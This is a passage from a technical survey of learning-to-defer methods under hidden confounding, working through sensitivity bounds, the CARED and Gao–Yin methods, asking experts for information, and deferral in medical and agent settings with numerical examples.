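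$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)}{1-e(x,u)}\bigg/\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}\;\le\;\Lambda.$$

If $\Lambda=1$, there is no hidden confounding. In the example, physicians treat half of all patients, so the odds of treatment are 1. They treat 80% of those with $U=1$, for odds of 4, and 20% of the others, for odds of 1/4. Both differ from the overall odds by a factor of 4, so $\Lambda=4$.

We can estimate the average score from treating everyone by letting each treated patient stand for several patients with the same record. If physicians treat half of these patients, each treated patient stands for two. But with $\Lambda=4$, the true chance of treatment could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, so a treated patient may stand for as few as 1.25 patients or as many as 5. In the worst case, each of the 40 good results stands for 1.25 patients and each of the 10 poor ones for 5. That makes 50 good results with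 a score of −2 and 50 poor ones with a score of 0, for an average of −1.0. The physicians' average of −1.2 is better, so a cautious system sends these patients to them.

In the best case, the good results stand for 5 patients each and the poor ones for 1.25, which gives a lower limit of −1.88. (Gao and Yin print −4, but no patient scores below −2.) Even −1.88 is too low, because the treated patients would then stand for 212.5 people when there are only 100. Requiring the total to be 100 raises the lower limit to −1.75. In *B-Learner*, Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023) call bounds sharp if they contain only values that could have produced the data.

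Whether the system defers to the physicians depends on the assumed $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda=2$, Gao and Yin's worst case for treating everyone is −1.33, which still looks better than deferring, so the system would wrongly treat all 100 patients. It switches to the physicians once $\Lambda$ exceeds about 2.7, or 3 with sharp bounds.

### Preparing for the worst case

Gao and Yin turn this reasoning into a training method. The system has a treatment policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each treatment for a record, and a router $r$, which here gives the probability of deferring. Its estimated risk is

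$$\mathbb E\big[r(X)\,(Y+c(X))\big]+\mathbb E\big[(1-r(X))\,\pi(M\mid X)\,W\,Y\big],$$

where $W$ is the number of patients that each past patient stands for, rescaled within each treatment group so that the weights average out correctly. The deferred part needs no weights, because the physicians' past outcomes already show how they perform. The automated part relies on past patients whose physicians happened to choose what the policy would choose.

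If $\tilde W$ is the weight computed from the ordinary propensity, the sensitivity model confines the true weight to

$$1+\frac{\tilde W-1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;W\;\le\;1+\Lambda(\tilde W-1).$$

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the policy and router fixed, and choose the allowed weights that make the system look worst. Cases that add most to the risk get their largest weight and the others get their smallest. After sorting the cases, the program only has to search for the point where the weights switch.
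2. Adjust the policy and router to lower the risk under those weights.

The method measures risk against a baseline, which can be a simple policy such as treating nobody, or the physicians' own record. Gao and Yin prove that if the system's worst-case risk is below the baseline's, then with enough data the system improves on the baseline, provided the true weights lie in the assumed range. This may require a lot of data. The error term shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, but it contains a factor of $1/\nu^2$, where $\nu$ is the smallest probability with which experts choose any treatment. If they give some patients a drug only 5% of the time, that factor is 400.

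Experts may also differ in what they notice, as when one loan officer visits applicants at home and another never leaves the office. Gao and Yin's personalised version gives each expert a separate $\Lambda$ and lets the router send each case to the model or to a particular expert. It estimates each expert's performance by reweighting past cases according to who handled them. This assumes that only $X$ determined which expert was assigned each case. If a hospital gave its most worrying patients to its best physician for reasons nobody recorded, that physician would look worse than the others.

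In simulated data with a true $\Lambda$ of about 12, the system beat the simulated physicians when the assumed $\Lambda$ was near the true one. A system with the same kind of worst-case training but no option to defer almost never beat them. Gao and Yin also used features from 10,459 credit applications and from a stroke trial, with three simulated experts in each. Two of the three experts had almost no private information ($\Lambda\approx1.1$) and the third had more ($\Lambda\approx2.7$). The personalised version did best when given these values. When the assumed values were too high, it did worse but still beat treating nobody or lending to nobody.

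### CARED

Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, propose CARED, a method that first estimates bounds on the average outcome of each treatment for each record. It uses these bounds to compute separate losses for treating, not treating and deferring, and then trains a classifier to choose among the three. CARED does not rely only on reweighting, which uses little of the data when the new policy often departs from past practice.

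The bounds come from Oprescu and colleagues' B-Learner. For the upper bound on $Y(1)$, the patients who were treated contribute their observed average $\mu_1$. The untreated patients are the uncertain part, and their average under treatment can be at most

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\Lambda}+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\,T,$$

where $T$ is the average of the highest $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of outcomes among the treated. In Gao and Yin's example, $\mu_1=-1.6$ and the highest fifth of the scores are all 0, so the untreated patients would average at most $-1.6/4=-0.4$. Averaging −0.4 with −1.6 gives −1.0, the same worst case as before. In practice, the B-Learner has to estimate the propensity, the averages and the tails with machine learning. It then applies a correction so that moderate errors in these estimates have only a small effect on the bounds.

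Write $[Y_1^-,Y_1^+]$ for the bounds with treatment and $[Y_0^-,Y_0^+]$ for those without. Higher outcomes are now better. For a past patient whose expert chose $m$ and whose outcome was $y$, the costs are

$$C(1)=Y_0^+-Y_1^-,\qquad C(0)=Y_1^+-Y_0^-,\qquad C(\perp)=Y_{1-m}^- -y,$$

where $\perp$ means "defer". The cost of treating is the most that the patient could lose by it: the best plausible outcome without treatment, minus the worst plausible outcome with it. The cost of deferring compares the option that the expert rejected with what actually happened. This is the conservative version. An optimistic version uses the upper bound $Y_{1-m}^+$ instead, which makes deferral more expensive.

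Suppose the bounds for one group of patients overlap, with [0.4, 0.7] for treatment and [0.5, 0.6] for no treatment. For a second group they don't overlap, with [0.7, 0.9] for treatment and [0.3, 0.5] for no treatment.

| Bounds | What the expert did | Outcome | Cost of treating | Cost of not treating | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Treated | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.15 |
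| Separate | Treated | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Separate | Did not treat | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

When the bounds overlap, either treatment could be worse. In this case, the expert's choice turned out well and deferral has the lowest loss. When the bounds don't overlap, deferral has the lowest loss if the expert chose the better treatment, and otherwise treating does.

CARED adapts Mozannar and Sontag's training loss by giving each option a weight equal to the highest of the three costs minus its own cost:

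$$-\sum_{j\in\{0,1,\perp\}}\Big(\max_k C(k)-C(j)\Big)\log p_j(x),$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to option $j$. For the overlapping case, the weights are 0 for treating, 0 for not treating and 0.35 for deferring, so this patient's case pushes the network entirely towards deferral.

Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that if the bounds contain both of a patient's potential outcomes, the option with the lowest loss is at least as good as both the expert's choice and a simpler rule that defers whenever the bounds leave open which treatment is better. However, the proof compares the options separately for each past case, where the loss from deferring depends on the expert's action and its outcome. For a new patient the system has only $x$, so it must choose the option with the lowest average loss among patients with that record.

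This can make CARED worse than the simpler rule. Suppose every patient in the second group would score 0.8 with treatment and 0.4 without, and that the experts treat 75% of them. Deferring has an average cost of $0.75\times(-0.5)+0.25\times0.3=-0.3$, which is lower than the −0.2 for treating. The system therefore defers, and patients average 0.7. Treating them all would give 0.8, and the bounds already show that treating is better. The optimistic version has an average deferral cost of −0.1, so it treats everyone.

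### Simulated patients and infant health

Ghoummaid and Shalit repeated Gao and Yin's simulation with 2,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases in each of ten trials. CARED outperformed the other methods and improved on the simulated expert at every assumed $\Lambda$. Gao and Yin's method improved on the expert only when the assumed $\Lambda$ was near the true value.

Their other experiment used data from the Infant Health and Development Program, an American trial that offered intensive child care and home visits to families of premature babies with low birth weight. The family characteristics are real, but the outcomes are simulated. The researchers hid one characteristic from the models to create confounding. They simulated an expert who always makes the best choice if the mother worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59% of cases, and otherwise follows the original treatment assignment.

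Across 1,000 versions of the data, CARED performed best when it deferred about 60% of cases, close to the share in which the expert was perfect. Ghoummaid and Shalit take this as a sign that the system had learned the expert's strengths. That seems likely, although a matching percentage doesn't prove that the system deferred the right families. Gao and Yin's method deferred only a small fraction of cases.

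The experiment provides less evidence about private information because, as in most earlier simulations, a recorded feature (here the mother's work) determined where the expert was reliable. The hidden characteristic biased the models' estimates of the treatment's effect, but a router could find the cases that the expert handled perfectly without allowing for that characteristic.

### A target that ignores single outcomes

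Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that CARED's cost of deferring depends on one patient's outcome, which may be largely luck. In their example, the expert treats a patient whose bounds are [5, 15] without treatment and [8, 18] with it. The cost of deferring is $5-17=-12$ if the patient's outcome is 17, but $5-9=-4$ if it is 9.

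The variation is real, but it doesn't change CARED's choice here. Treating has a loss of 7 and not treating has a loss of 13, so deferring has the lowest loss either way. Luck also averages out over many patients with similar records. The objection matters more for small datasets, like the infant-health data, which has 470 training cases in each version.

Li and colleagues train their system towards a target that depends only on the bounds. The target probability of deferring is the length of the overlap between the two intervals divided by the length of their combined range. In the example, the overlap is from 8 to 15 and the combined range from 5 to 18, so this probability is $7/13\approx0.54$. The method then divides the difference between the intervals' midpoints, 10 and 13, by the length of the combined range, so that wide bounds lead to less confident choices. After a standard conversion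 to probabilities, the target is 0.61 for treating and 0.39 for not treating. These two add up to 1 without the deferral probability because the method handles deferral separately.

The system picks the option with the highest of the three numbers, so a model that matched this target exactly would treat the patient. One of the two treatment probabilities is always at least 0.5, so the system defers only if the overlap between the intervals covers more than half their combined range. The overlapping bounds from before, [0.4, 0.7] and [0.5, 0.6], give a deferral target of 0.33 and treatment probabilities of 0.5 each. The system would then choose a treatment arbitrarily instead of asking the expert.

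On 200 versions of the infant-health data, the method achieved better outcomes than nearly all the other learned policies and deferred less than a third as often as CARED. In Gao and Yin's simulation, it also had nearly the best results and was stable across values of $\Lambda$. Li and colleagues report that CARED did considerably worse in this simulation when the assumed $\Lambda$ was far from the true one, but Ghoummaid and Shalit found it robust there. This disagreement, which may come from how each team trained the models, is a reason not to rely heavily on either ranking.

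A more basic weakness is that the target doesn't depend on how well the expert performs. If two experts' records give the same bounds, the system defers to both equally often, even if one gets much better results. Rejection learning has the same limitation. Li and colleagues prove that a model which fits the target closely will do nearly as well as the policy the target implies, but they don't prove that this policy is good.

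### The same patients under each rule

Gao and Yin's 100 patients make it possible to compare the rules directly. In the original example the physicians use the hidden fact well. Now suppose a different group of physicians misreads it, treating 10 of the 50 patients with $U=1$ and 40 of the 50 others. These physicians average only −0.3, although treating everyone would still give −1.0. The true $\Lambda$ is 4 in both cases. With sharp bounds, that value of $\Lambda$ and unlimited data, the rules choose as follows:

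| Rule | Physicians use the hidden fact well | Physicians misread it |
|---|---|---|
| *Best choice* | *defer* | *treat everyone* |
| Trust the records | treat everyone | treat everyone |
| Defer if the bounds overlap | treat everyone | defer |
| Gao and Yin, compared with the physicians | defer | defer |
| CARED, conservative | defer | defer |
| CARED, optimistic | treat everyone | treat everyone |
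| Li and colleagues' target | treat everyone | treat everyone |

No rule is right in both columns. For the skilled physicians, the bounds are −1.75 to −1.0 with treatment and −0.88 to −0.5 without. The two ranges don't overlap, so treatment is certainly better on average, and rules that use only the bounds assign treatment to everyone. The physicians do better than these rules because their private information helps them identify the patients who are better off without treatment. Bounds on the average patient don't capture this benefit.

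For the physicians who misread the hidden fact, treating everyone could give an average anywhere from −1.0 to −0.25. Their actual average of −0.3 lies within that range, so a system that must never do worse than the physicians has to keep deferring to them. The skilled physicians' average of −1.2 also lies within their own range for treating everyone. The records are therefore not enough to decide whether to defer in either case. The rules differ in which mistake they risk, and the operator's choice among them should depend on whether independent evidence shows that the experts use their information well.

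### Averages and individuals

CARED's theorem assumes bounds that contain each patient's own potential outcomes, but the B-Learner only estimates bounds on the average outcome for patients with the same record. If patients either recover (1) or don't (0), bounds of [0.4, 0.7] can be correct for the average and still contain no individual's outcome, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to any of them.

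Wider bounds wouldn't help. If some patients with a given record would recover under either treatment and others wouldn't, the only interval that covers all their outcomes is [0, 1]. With those bounds, acting always has a loss of 1 and deferring has a loss of 0 or −1, so CARED would defer every case.

Even the bounds on averages may be wrong for particular groups. Oprescu and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the sharp bounds if the models of the outcome distribution's tails and at least one of the other components are accurate. If the tail models are wrong, their main guarantee is that the bounds on the treatment's effect are valid on average over all cases. Bounds can meet this guarantee while being too narrow for older patients and too wide for younger ones. A router makes a separate decision for each record, so errors that cancel across the population can still send the wrong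 patients to the expert.

### Choosing Λ

No one can determine the true $\Lambda$ from the records. Oprescu and colleagues note that data on features, treatments and outcomes aren't enough to tell whether there is any hidden confounding. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes policymakers setting $\Lambda$ from their prior beliefs about how strong the confounding is.

The most common aid to choosing $\Lambda$ is to treat a recorded feature as if it were hidden. Suppose physicians treat half of the patients with a certain record, and 60% of the smokers among those patients. Knowing that a patient smokes raises the odds of treatment from 1 to 1.5, so a hidden fact as influential as smoking would need a $\Lambda$ of about 1.5. Gao and Yin suggest doing this with groups of related features too. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) builds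 the comparison into the model by bounding hidden confounding at a chosen multiple of measured confounding. The analyst then has to judge whether the private information could matter, say, twice as much as the most important recorded feature.

Comparing a hidden factor with a recorded one still requires a judgement about something nobody measured. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) points out that, under the marginal sensitivity model, the comparison assumes that leaving out either factor causes the same worst-case error for an individual. The comparison is most useful when researchers already have a good idea of what drives treatment decisions. They often lack this knowledge when physicians have private information, since physicians go to the bedside to find what the record doesn't contain.

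Rare but decisive facts are especially hard to handle, because $\Lambda$ has to cover every value of $U$, however uncommon. If physicians treat half of the patients with a given record but only 1% of those who mention a certain allergy, $\Lambda$ must be at least 99. If they never treat patients with the allergy, no finite $\Lambda$ is large enough. So facts like Meehl's broken leg, which give the best reason to consult an expert, either make the bounds very wide or violate the model.

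Another approach is to calculate how large $\Lambda$ would have to be to change the decision. Oprescu and colleagues did this when estimating how eligibility for a 401(k), an American pension plan, affected the wealth of 9,915 people. Earlier studies that assumed no hidden confounding had found a strong positive effect. With $\Lambda$ at about 1.8, roughly half of the estimated effects could have been negative. For Gao and Yin's patients, the hospital would only need to decide whether $\Lambda$ is plausibly above 3.

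Outside evidence can sometimes help in choosing $\Lambda$. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* uses a job-training study that assigned eligibility at random, which gives bounds on the training's effect that don't depend on $\Lambda$ and serve as a reference point. Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest instead choosing $\Lambda$ to produce the number of deferrals that the experts can handle. This is practical, but $\Lambda$ then reflects the experts' workload, and the bounds computed from it may no longer contain the truth.

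### Whether the expert will act as before

All three methods use experts' past performance to estimate the result of deferring. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that CARED can't allow for a different expert, and that experts may behave differently once the system is running.

Small changes in $\gamma$ can reverse the decision. In Gao and Yin's example, the physicians do better than treating everyone only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.17. A new physician who ignores the hidden fact has $\gamma=0$ and averages −0.75, so sending patients to this physician is worse than treating everyone.

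Experts' accuracy can vary even within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also found nine people whose accuracy in labelling everyday images dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

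A deferral system can change the expert's performance by changing which cases the expert sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three kinds of deferral system on chest X-rays in which one class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the systems deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the cases in the rare class. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images of the kind that such a system had deferred. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy, whichever type it was, were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced mix. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis, and the participants were not specialists. But if physicians react in a similar way, they will do worse on deferred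 patients than their past results on ordinary patients suggest.

### Simulated outcomes

To score a treatment policy on past patients, researchers need to know what would have happened under the other treatment. So the experiments with these three methods all use simulated outcomes, even where the patients' features are real.

The simulated experts are also unusually helpful. In Gao and Yin's simulation, which the later papers reuse, the hidden information is whether treatment is better for the patient. The expert's odds of treating are multiplied by $\Lambda$ if treatment is better and divided by $\Lambda$ if it is worse. The hidden information therefore always shifts the expert toward the better choice, by the largest amount the sensitivity model allows. With a true $\Lambda$ of about 12, an expert who would otherwise treat half of the patients treats 92% of those who benefit. None of these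 experts misreads the hidden information as the second group of physicians did, so the simulation can't show how often a rule would keep deferring to experts who do.

Gao and Yin also ran one test with real human decisions, in which five annotators had judged whether sentences from papers were scientific. Their system did best over a wide range of assumed $\Lambda$. But the annotators saw only the sentence, which the model also received. The researchers created the confounding afterwards by deleting cases with especially high or low simulated outcomes.

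A hospital could get more direct evidence by randomly assigning patients to either the deferral system or physicians alone and comparing their outcomes. This would not require choosing a value for $\Lambda$ or guessing unobserved outcomes.

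## Asking for the information instead of handing over the decision

A deferral system hands the physician the whole case, even when the model lacks only one fact. In the earlier example of 100 bleeding patients with identical records, 20 use blood thinners. The model alone gets 75 patients right and the physician alone gets 71. If a nurse asks every patient about blood thinners before anyone decides, and the model receives the answers, it can admit all 20 who take them. Since 13 of those 20 need admission, the model gets 13 of them right instead of 7, and the total rises to 81 without a physician. If the system instead sends those 20 to the physician, who gets 19 right, the total rises to 87, which an ordinary router couldn't achieve.

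The nurse's question is worth asking just to improve the model's predictions if the burden of asking it is equivalent to less than 0.06 of an error per patient. Sending the 20 patients on to the physician is then worthwhile if the burden of each review is equivalent to less than 0.30 of an error.

### Vital signs and an oral history

Pugnana and colleagues constructed an extreme case, a task with four equally likely labels. The model has the vital signs and the physician has the patient's oral history, each coded as 0 or 1.

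| Vital signs | Oral history | Correct label | Model must guess between | Physician must guess between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | A and B | A and C |
| 0 | 1 | B | A and B | B and D |
| 1 | 0 | C | C and D | A and C |
| 1 | 1 | D | C and D | B and D |

As described earlier, a router gets only half the patients right, while a model with both readings is always right. Even a router with hindsight would fail whenever the model and the physician both guessed wrong, which happens for a quarter of patients if their guesses are independent. If the system obtains the history for a share $s$ of patients, its accuracy is $(1+s)/2$, so obtaining it for 40% of patients gives 70% accuracy.

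The model can infer the history from the physician's guess, so the physician doesn't have to report it. Suppose the vital signs narrow the label to A or B, and the physician guesses D. The guess is wrong, but the physician guesses D only when the history is 1, so the label must be B. A model that takes the guess as an input can therefore get every patient right, although the guesses are right only half the time. Deferral fails here because it discards the vital signs.

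### Which cases to ask about

Pugnana and colleagues call their method learning to ask. It uses a standard model $f(X)$ and an enriched model $g(X,Z)$, where $Z$ is whatever the expert supplies, such as a prediction, a confidence rating, a test result or a written report. Plain deferral is the special case in which $Z$ is the expert's decision and $g$ repeats it.

The expected gain from asking at $x$ is

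$$\Delta(x)=\mathbb E\big[\ell(Y,f(X))\mid X=x\big]-\mathbb E\big[\ell(Y,g(X,Z))\mid X=x\big].$$

If the expert has time for at most a share $\beta$ of cases, the best rule is to ask about the cases with the largest positive gains until that share is reached. This limit has the same effect as charging a fee for each question equal to the gain at the cut-off. The rule does not cover choosing between experts.

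In the invented hospital, suppose physicians report what the examination showed and whether it was conclusive. Asking then raises accuracy by 0.30 on ambiguous records and by 0.01 on clear ones. A budget of 20% of patients should go entirely to ambiguous records, for an overall accuracy of $0.70+0.2\times0.30=0.76$. A budget of 60% covers all the ambiguous records and some clear ones, for 0.851, but 50% would already have given 0.85. (The theorem assumes that gains vary continuously. In the four-label task every patient has the same gain, so no gain exceeds the cut-off and the rule as written asks about nobody. The system would have to pick patients at random.)

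Training can go in stages:

1. Train $g$ on past cases that include the features, the expert's input and the outcome.
2. Treat the predictions of $g$ as if they were an expert's, and train $f$ and the router with an ordinary learning-to-defer loss.
3. On separate cases, find the cut-off that uses up the budget.

Another option is to train all three parts together. Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising their joint loss finds an error-free combination of models and router if one exists. They have no such guarantee for the usual case, where some errors are unavoidable.

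They first tested both versions on simulated data with four labels, where the expert and the model each had two of the four features. The enriched model received only the expert's predicted label, yet the system was roughly 20% more accurate than the expert when it asked about every case. Joint training beat deferral at every budget. Training in stages did worse than deferral when the budget was 30% or less, because it relied on the enriched model and neglected the standard one.

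The other test involved judging whether patients were healthy from about 4,400 chest X-rays, each labelled by at least three physicians. When the simulated expert gave only a yes or no, learning to ask did no better than deferral, as the earlier argument about the four rules for such answers would suggest. When the expert input was the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, the gain over deferral reached about 5%. This comparison gave asking an advantage, because the shares summarised several physicians' opinions while the deferral system received a single answer drawn from them. The test also involved no private information, since the physicians labelled the same images that the model received.

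### Four ways to use an expert

Systems differ in what they take from the expert and in who has the last word.

| Design | What the expert supplies | Who decides | Data needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deferral | A decision | Expert, on deferred cases | Features, expert decisions, outcomes |
| Corrected answer | An answer | System | The same, plus a continuing supply of outcomes |
| Added feature | A fact, rating or text | Model | Features, the expert's input, outcomes |
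| Extra material for the expert | A decision | Expert | Decisions with and without the material, outcomes |

Plain deferral uses the optimal rule described at the start, and learning to ask is the general method for added features. The other two designs need more explanation.

### Correcting the answer before using it

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* gives the example of a weather model that follows day-to-day changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose the system's own forecast has a mean squared error of 9. The outside forecast is 3 degrees too high on average, with a random error of variance 1, so its mean squared error is 10. If the outside forecast carries a fee of 2, using it unchanged has a total cost of 12, so a system that can only defer would never buy it. Subtracting 3 degrees from the outside forecast reduces its mean squared error to 1 and the total cost to 3, so a system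 that can make this correction should buy it every time.

The method, which learns as cases arrive, works like this:

1. Observe the features, the system's own prediction $h(X)$, the available experts and their fees.
2. For each expert, use past answers to fix a correction $\Delta$, which is a function of how far the expert's answer differs from $h(X)$.
3. Estimate how much each expert's corrected answer would lower the error, subtract the fee, and add a bonus if that estimate is uncertain.
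4. Consult the expert with the highest score if it is positive. Otherwise use $h(X)$.
5. After a consultation, predict $M+\Delta(M-h(X))$.
6. Observe the outcome and update the estimates.

The correction can do more than remove a constant bias. If $\Delta$ equals minus half the disagreement, the final prediction is halfway between the expert's answer and the model's, so it still uses the model's information. The experiments used cubic corrections, which can also treat large and small disagreements differently.

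Step 3 includes a bonus because the system has to judge an expert while it is still learning how to correct that expert. Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert can seem not worth asking, and a system that stops asking will never learn otherwise. The paper proves that, with high probability, the total extra loss over $T$ cases grows no faster than $\sqrt T\log(T+1)$, compared with a system that already knows the best corrections and whom to ask. The average extra loss per case therefore shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the best corrections and the resulting errors follow linear models in the chosen features, that asking doesn't change the outcome, and that the outcome becomes known after every case. Weather forecasting meets the last two conditions, but a hospital that sees test results only for the patients it tests fails the last one.

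On four data streams, one simulated and three with real temperature or weather measurements, the method cost about 2% to 7% less than the best of seven methods that did not correct the experts' answers. In one stream, raising the fee for consulting an expert fiftyfold cut the share of cases in which the method did so from 96% to 0.1%. Most of the advantage seems to come from correcting the answers, because a simpler router with the same corrections did equally well on three of the four streams. The experts were prediction models and simulated sensors, and a physician's bias may be less stable than a sensor's, especially if the physician learns that the system adjusts for it.

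### Giving the expert more to go on

The system can also give the expert information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* studies a system that chooses an expert and a source of extra information for that expert, before seeing what the source contains. Its example is a bank with two fraud detectors, one specialised in transactions and the other in account security. The bank can pay for the account's recent transactions or for a report on the device used. The calculation below uses invented error rates, a fee of 0.02 for either detector and a fee of 0.05 for either source.

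| Detector | Error, no source | Error, transactions | Error, device report | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17, with transactions |
| Account security | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.15, with device report |

Without extra information, the transaction detector is the better choice, with a loss of 0.22 against 0.27. A system that picked the detector first and then the source would end up with a loss of 0.17. The best rule first finds the source that gives each detector its lowest loss, counting no source as an option, and then compares the detectors.

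Training such a system is harder than the rule suggests. One natural approach multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source. The paper proves that this can pick the wrong expert even with unlimited data, because a high-cost source that would never be chosen still counts against the expert. With one version of the loss, the system picks an expert whose two options both cost 0.20 over one whose options cost 0.10 and 0.90.

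The paper's own method avoids this:

1. Choose one expert working without extra information as the reference. Its errors are available for every past case with a known outcome.
2. Estimate how often the reference is wrong at $x$.
3. For every other pairing of expert and source, estimate the error rate when the reference is right and when it is wrong.
4. Average those two rates, add the fees and choose the cheapest pairing.

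If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and a pairing errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong, the pairing's overall error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. Calculating it this way makes every past case useful for estimating the reference's error rate, even cases where nobody consulted a source.

On a fact-checking task and a fraud task, the method had the lowest average cost at every fee tested, though some margins were small, such as 0.576 against 0.584. All the experts were models, which can judge the same case repeatedly with different information. Physicians remember cases, so collecting the same kind of data from them would require different physicians for each version of a case or long gaps between readings.

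Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues did test people. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, study when to show a person a model's advice, with the person always making the final decision. Their rule is as follows:

1. Collect decisions on the same cases from people who saw the advice and people who didn't.
2. Train one predictor of human error for each condition.
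3. Show the advice where it is expected to lower the error most, within a budget, and never where it is expected to raise it.

This measures the value of information as people actually use it, and that value can be negative. When people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, they were about 79% accurate without advice and 76% when they always received it. The learned rule reached about 81% by showing advice only for the roughly 30% of emails where it was most promising. For noisy photographs, always showing advice raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and the rule did only slightly better.

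Two further studies with 545 participants compared the rule with letting people request advice themselves. The rule led to higher accuracy on photographs (80% against 77%) but made no significant difference on emails. People followed the advice on emails 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% when they had not. Those who request advice are probably less sure of their own answer, which may explain part of the gap. Accuracy on emails would have been 85% instead of 82% if the system had used the model's answer whenever it showed advice, rather than leaving the decision to the person.

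### When the person has to learn too

A person who receives recommendations also has to learn how to interpret them. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) describes this as a repeated problem with two players who want the same result. In each round, the machine receives its own information and sends a recommendation. The person combines the recommendation with private information and acts, and then both players see the action and how well it turned out. "Opacity" in the title means that neither player can see the decision rules the other is considering.

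Suppose the machine has $N_1$ rules for advising, the person has $N_2$ rules for responding, and there are $K$ actions. Regret is the total reward they lose over $T$ rounds compared with the best pair of rules. If they shared all their information and knew each other's rules, they could keep the expected regret below $\sqrt{2TK\ln(N_1N_2)}$. If some information is private or they don't know each other's rules, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times $\sqrt{TN_1}$, even if there are only two actions and the person never changes how they respond.

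When the person has private information, $N_1$ moves outside the logarithm, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 ways of advising doubles the number of cases needed to guarantee the same average regret. With shared information, one outcome is evidence about every way of advising that would have led to the same action. With private information, the machine can't work out what the person would have done after a different recommendation, so it has to try each way of advising separately.

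Bordt and von Luxburg show that the players can come close to this limit if the person chooses which advising program the machine runs and learns from the results. Developers already do something similar when they build a few candidate programs and test each one with doctors.

Plain deferral is much easier to learn because it restricts both sides. The person's way of deciding stays fixed, and the machine can only take one of the $K$ actions or hand over the case. The regret is then at most $\sqrt{8T(K+1)\ln N_1}$, so by this bound, going from 1,000 routers to 2,000 requires only about 10% more cases. When the system defers a patient, the physician's decision doesn't depend on which router sent the patient, so the outcome is evidence about every router that would have deferred that patient. Outcomes can't be shared this way between different versions of a coloured heat map or a written explanation,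 because each version might lead the physician to a different decision.

The same reasoning favours having the expert answer before seeing anything from the model, because the system can then try any number of correction rules or enriched models on the same past answers. However, these are worst-case results for idealised learners, and the galaxy-classification experiment in the previous section showed that real experts' behaviour doesn't stay fixed.

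### Turning an observation into a recorded feature

Bordt and von Luxburg's examples of private information in medicine include undigitised parts of a patient's history and diseases that run in the family. A hospital could add a question about either to its intake form if the answer improves predictions enough to justify the time it takes to ask.

The hospital has to be careful about which patients' answers it learns from. Suppose physicians ask about blood thinners only when a patient looks unwell. Among patients with a given record who take blood thinners, 60% of those who look unwell have an adverse outcome, compared with 20% of the others. The recorded answers all come from patients who looked unwell, so a model will learn that blood thinners mean a 60% risk. If half of all patients with this record who take blood thinners look well, the actual risk is 40%, and the model will overestimate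 it once the nurse starts asking everyone.

A blank field is also informative because it suggests that the physician saw no reason to ask, but it stops suggesting this once the question becomes routine. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* states the condition for avoiding these problems. Whether the system obtains a piece of information may depend on the recorded features and past cases, but not on the current outcome or what the information would show. Every case must also have a known, positive chance of being selected. The simplest way to do this is to ask a random sample of patients. If the nurse asks one patient in four, each answer counts four times in training to account for the patients who weren't asked.

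After adding the question, the hospital can repeat ExpertTest with the answer included in $X$ to check whether physicians are using other information missing from the record.

Physicians notice some things they can't put into words, so they can't enter them on a form. The system can still use their decision as an input, or their rating of how worried they are on a scale from 0 to 10. Free text preserves more detail, but a note written after the decision may mention the decision or the treatment that followed. A model trained on such notes will do worse when it has to predict before the decision is made.

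Asking also saves little if the physician has to examine the patient to answer. The hospital pays for the examination either way, and the physician also has to write up the findings. The case for asking is strongest when a nurse or the patient can supply a fact, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, with little effort. When the physician has already done the examination and can't easily explain the result, it makes more sense to let the physician decide.

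### AI agents that ask for missing context

AI agents that carry out long tasks face a similar choice, because people often leave out preferences or requirements. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. One coding agent might need to know which time zone defines a business day, and another whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each agent can search existing records for the answer, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer.

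Every failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. After one failure the chance falls to 17%, and after two to 10%. If the agent has other work to do, it can be better to ask before searching looks hopeless, because the person may answer while the agent continues.

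Answering one question also delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task separately can always choose the best question to answer next. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules. Hospitals have the same problem when a physician is busy, and a fixed fee per consultation does not account for the patients who are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies deferral to experts with queues, where feedback arrives late and only for the cases that the system selected.

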